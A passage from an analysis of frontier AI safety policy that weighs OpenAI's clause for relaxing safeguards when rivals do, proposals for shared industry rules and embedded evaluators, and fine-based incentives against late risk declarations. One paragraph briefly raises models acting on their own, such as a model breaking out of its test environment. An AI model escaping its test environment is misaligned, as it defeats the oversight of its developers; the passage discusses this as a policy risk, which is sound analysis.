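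OpenAI argues that when another developer releases a model without safeguards, the risk to everyone rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. This argument has some merit. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model mostly blocks legitimate users, some of whom may move to the less careful company. Writing the exception down is also better than quietly dropping a safeguard under pressure, since outsiders can check whether OpenAI met the exception's conditions.

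Critics expected the clause to make competition worse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who thought it showed that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was glad that companies publish their thinking, but worried about OpenAI changing its standards just as models approached the risks in question.

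If several companies adopted such a clause, none could be the first to use it, because each would need a less careful rival to justify doing so. But one developer without such a policy could give all the others grounds to weaken their safeguards. The clause also gives a company a reason to judge its rivals' safeguards harshly.

It probably has less effect on early preparation. With the numbers above, preparing early would still be worthwhile unless there was more than about a 73% chance that a rival's release would let OpenAI relax its requirements so far that the preparation was wasted.

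OpenAI's argument is much weaker for models that act on their own. A criminal who already has one dangerous model may gain little from a second. But a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to break out of its test environment, and two such models are more dangerous than one. The clause covers all three of OpenAI's tracked areas, including AI self-improvement, without distinguishing between people misusing a model and a model acting on its own.

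### Proposals for shared rules

A rule that binds every leading developer could reduce the cost of waiting. Suppose $3 million of the $5 million daily gain comes from customers who would otherwise go to a rival. If the rival had to wait too, v would fall to $2 million. Early preparation would still be profitable, since it would earn $60 million and cost $40 million, and the penalty needed to deter a late declaration would fall from $1 billion to $400 million.

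The benefit would often be smaller in practice. A shared rule stops a rival only when the rival's model has crossed the threshold and its safety case is unfinished. A rival that has completed its case can keep selling while others wait, which gives every developer a strong reason to prepare.

Both leading companies called for shared rules in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that all frontier developers accept embedded evaluators and that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments would follow where possible. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. About a week later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident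 reporting across countries.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post of 30 November that also proposed shared safety checks.

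Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also write that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Read literally, this is stricter than a stop rule for release, because the developer would have to make its safety case before crossing the threshold and there would be no interim period.

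Perplexity could help define the threshold, because developers can forecast it fairly well before a large training run, whereas dangerous abilities often surprise them. It would also be harder to argue over than words such as "many" and "hardened". But perplexity is a poor measure of what a model can do after reinforcement learning, which may make the model much better at hacking but no better at predicting text. Companies would also have to test on the same text and keep that text out of training.

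Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or who would check, so both F and q in the example are left blank. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismisses the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of a proposal without a first limit, but governments could still fill in the missing parts.

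Amodei's proposal would help more with detection, because evaluators with the same access as employees could greatly raise the chance that someone notices a late declaration. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision because bank supervisors have serious government penalties behind them. The example supports Karpf's objection, since a $1 million fine would not deter a company that stood to gain $100 million, even if evaluators caught every violation.

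Amodei asked in November for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability for harm, but not rely on it alone. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough, because "the incentives do not line up". Liability is especially weak against late declarations, since most of them would injure nobody and so lead to no lawsuit.

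Reece observes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it becomes. These concerns lead to rules that affect preparation differently. A fixed wait of 14 or 60 days does not reward developers for finishing the safety case early, because they must wait just as long when it is ready. A threshold that developers can pass as soon as they show adequate safeguards gives them a reason to finish early. A law could combine the two by setting a short minimum wait and extending it until the safety case is complete.

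### Which assumptions matter, and what companies have done

Under a stop rule, early preparation would still pay for itself at three times the cost. This result depends more on how many days preparation saves. If it saved fewer than eight, it would not be worth $40 million, and the need to get much of the evidence from the finished model can limit the savings.

The result on late declarations depends mainly on q and F, and 0.1 may well be too low for a company with outside evaluators and hundreds of employees who read its risk reports. Besides the fine, a company caught hiding a dangerous model could lose customers, face lawsuits or have the government take the model off the market. The example also gives every day the same value, but the first weeks of a lead over competitors may be worth far more than later ones, which would make late declarations more tempting.

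OpenAI's handling of Astra contradicts the simplest version of the example, in which a company facing a maximum Californian fine of $1 million would have kept quiet in August. OpenAI instead announced its doubts within days of the tests. Hiding them would have been risky because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, government agencies and safety groups were going to help test the model. The Hugging Face break-in had also just made the company's reputation for safety more fragile. The formal determination fits the example better, since OpenAI made it two days before release, when doing so had almost no downside for the company.

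Anthropic's latest delay is harder to attribute to fines. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the decision. At $5 million a day, a six-week delay would cost $210 million, although Anthropic may make up some of the time later.

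Amodei explains such choices by saying that caution also benefits the company. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, the example leaves out a benefit of declaring early. But only caution that people can see brings this benefit, so it is weakest for internal deployment. Karpf also notes that Amodei has not been concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

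The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to involve the weak arguments and late declarations we would expect from the example, but they also have innocent explanations, so they are poor evidence either way.

The evidence on deadlines is stronger and comes from outside AI. Boeing's fix for the 737 MAX was late and the drug trials were overdue, but neither delay automatically took a product out of use.
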